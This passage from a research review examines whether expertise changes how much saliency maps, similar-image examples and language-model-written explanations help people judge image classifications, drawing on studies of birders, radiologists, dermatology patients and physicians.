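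That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Scores varied widely among the five people with Grad-CAM, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true gap between the two groups anywhere from 2 points in favour of Grad-CAM to 19 points in favour of similar images. If one of the five had scored 20 points higher, the Grad-CAM average would have risen from 68% to 72%, about the same as the lay users' average. A study with this much variation would need about 75 experts in each group to detect a difference of 4 points reliably.

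The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited people who knew saliency methods well for the Grad-CAM group and people who knew nearest-neighbour methods well for the other.

Experts scored 68% with Grad-CAM maps, but none of them worked with the confidence score alone, so it is unknown whether the maps helped or harmed them. Lay users scored 72.6% with the maps and 72.4% without them, a benefit of 0.2 points.

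AI experts scored 68.0% with Grad-CAM and lay users scored 72.6%, but this difference also doesn't show that experts use Grad-CAM less well, because the researchers screened lay users more strictly. For the ImageNet test, they kept only lay users who had answered all ten check questions correctly, but they kept one expert in each group who had missed one.

A second comparison of AI experts and lay users used a different kind of explanation. In a further experiment with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues tested whether familiarity with convolutional networks helps people predict which of two photographs will strongly activate a feature map. They expected experts to do better but found no significant difference. Participants could solve the task by comparing the photographs with example images, which may not require knowledge of networks. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed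 a moderate advantage for experts.

AI experts' training may matter more when they look for faults in a network, as in Balayn and colleagues' *How can explainability methods be used to support bug identification in computer vision models?* (2022). Developers can run further tests when a map looks suspicious, whereas participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study could only accept or reject the label.

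### What birdwatchers want from an explanation

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Participants ranged from new birders to ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to professional. The researchers had no access to Merlin's network, so they showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar training images, lists of named features, and boxes that matched parts of the bird to parts of training photographs.

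Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them intuitive or attractive, and others strongly disliked them. Ten of the 20 complained that the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird". The counts below come from matching the published participant codes to participants' backgrounds.

| Background | Little | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
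| Knowledge of birds: called heatmaps too coarse | 2 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Knowledge of AI: called heatmaps too coarse | 3 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 5 |

People in every group made the complaint. It was more common among those with at least some experience of birds (8 of 13) than among beginners (2 of 7), perhaps because birders know that one small mark can distinguish two species. But the groups were very small, and people who did not raise the complaint may still have agreed with it.

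In one case, the app confused a marsh wren with a house wren. A participant with a high level of knowledge in both fields pointed out that the heatmap did not highlight the white eyebrow, which a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks. A beginner looking at the same heatmap would not have known that anything was missing.

Fourteen participants liked the boxes with matching parts best, and many said this was how birders think or teach. Reactions to the lists of named features depended more on background. People with little knowledge of AI tended to find the numbers overwhelming. Those who worked with AI found all four kinds of explanation intuitive, and some wanted more technical detail. Two participants who knew about explanation methods asked how faithfully such explanations would reflect what the app was doing.

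All participants wanted information that would help them use the app better, such as when to trust it or how to take a photograph it could identify. Heatmaps did poorly at this, since users who learn that the bird's body mattered still don't know to take a different photograph. These findings are opinions about mock-ups, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether any of the explanations improved identifications.

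### Wrong explanations and knowledge of birds

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people with different levels of birding knowledge to name the species in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion and an explanation. One group read written explanations and the other saw example photographs. Some explanations were deliberately wrong, even when the suggestion was right.

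According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly those who were not bird experts. An experienced birder can compare an explanation with the photograph and ignore it if the two don't match.

This protection may not extend to saliency maps. A birder can notice that a written explanation is wrong about the beak or the colour, but cannot tell from knowledge of birds which areas of the image the network used. An unfaithful map that covers the distinguishing mark could therefore convince even an expert.

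One of Kim and colleagues' participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach learners something false. Spitzer and colleagues' *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* provides evidence for this from another subject. In their study, people received written explanations while classifying architectural styles, and those given incorrect explanations were later worse at the task on their own.

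### Radiologists and other physicians

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the four-group design. Its participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist.

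The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the less specialised physicians benefited considerably more. But one significant and one non-significant result do not establish a difference between the groups. The relevant figure is

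$$5.7 - 3.4 = 2.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the difference in benefit anywhere from about 5 points in the radiologists' favour to 9 points in the other physicians' favour. The study therefore can't show which group benefits more.

The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

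A senior radiologist placed the arrows, which were not saliency maps, and six more radiologists checked the material. The arrows therefore show what a perfectly placed highlight might achieve, but they had little effect on physicians' confidence in either group.

Gaube and colleagues also gave only correct advice and counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. Arrows that only made physicians more compliant would therefore have produced the same gain. In an earlier study with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that their own participants would have failed too. If the arrows made the less specialised physicians more willing to agree, those physicians' accuracy could also fall the most when the advice is wrong.

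Experience may also matter within a specialty, but few studies have enough participants to test this. Famiglini and colleagues' study of map detail, for example, had 16 clinicians, so splitting them evenly by experience would leave eight in each group.

### Skin photographs shown to the public and to doctors

The largest experiments on this question concern skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Their main finding, that explanations mislead lay people more than physicians, applies to explanations written by a language model. The saliency maps had a much smaller effect.

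Each lay participant decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph once with the AI system's prediction and once without it. The prediction was wrong for two of the 12. One group saw the prediction with only a confidence score. The others saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

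The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | All photographs | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the change came from the prediction itself. Compared with the prediction alone, Grad-CAM added 0.9 points when the prediction was right and subtracted 0.7 points when it was wrong. Given the published margins of error, its overall effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. The written explanations added 4.8 points when the prediction was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong.

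The written explanations probably persuaded people because they named medical signs that people could not check. In one example, the AI system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. That sounds like good evidence to someone who does not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. A Grad-CAM map gives no such reasons. Even when three dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, the written ones helped people 11.7 points more than Grad-CAM if the prediction was right.

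The physicians had a harder task because they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction with only a confidence score helped them most, so Grad-CAM gave them no added benefit on average.

With written explanations, experienced physicians benefited whether the prediction was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the tasks may partly explain it. Physicians who start at 11.5% can lose at most 11.5 points by following a wrong prediction, while lay people, who started at 69.7%, could lose far more. In a choice between two answers, following a wrong prediction also always produces an error that the person might otherwise have avoided, whereas a physician who would have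 been wrong anyway loses nothing.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, the effect of the AI's persuasive language weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. Like the lay participants, the physicians did worse on cases the AI predicted wrongly when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

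### Whether lay users can stand in for experts

Researchers often test explanations on lay users because experts are scarce and expensive. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič and colleagues (2021) had 60 people without medical training judge explanations of medical images. Lay participants can report whether a display is confusing or whether they understand what the colours mean, but they have no diagnosis of their own to check the map against.

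Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, separated the effect of knowing the images from other differences between people. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits, half of them familiar Arabic numerals and half from the Kannada script used in southern India. Every classification came with three similar training images as an explanation. With the Kannada digits, people took longer and found it harder to tell correct classifications from wrong ones. They also judged the helpfulness of the explanations differently.

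The same people therefore behaved like experts with one set of digits and like novices with the other. This suggests that lay users may resemble radiologists reading X-rays more closely when they look at familiar objects than when they look at X-rays. With familiar objects, they can check the label themselves, as radiologists can with X-rays. The experiment does not measure how much the explanations helped, because participants saw them for every digit.

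Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Seeing similar training images helped lay users reject wrong labels for everyday objects, but made them accept more wrong labels for dog breeds. Testing lay users on everyday photographs might therefore predict doctors' responses to an explanation better than testing lay users on scans.

Studies with lay users are still an imperfect substitute for studies with experts. A photograph of a chair is easier to judge than most scans, and professional habits affect how people read a saliency map. For example, pathologists associate red with malignancy, which a test with lay users would probably not have revealed.

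Trust ratings are especially risky to generalize from lay users to experts. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which domain experts trusted a system less if they saw its errors early. The timing of the errors made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy despite seeing many errors. High trust among lay users may therefore be a poor predictor of how experts will react to a system that makes mistakes early in its use.

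Lay users are better substitutes for experts when the task is to predict the network's output and neither group can rely on prior knowledge, as with the leaves in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Lay users may also reveal errors that experts are less prone to, such as being misled by fluent text. But researchers still need to test experts for overreliance, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment followed a biased network despite their medical knowledge.

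A saliency map that does not help lay users could still help an expert. For example, the heatmap of the wren helped the birder who noticed the missing eyebrow.
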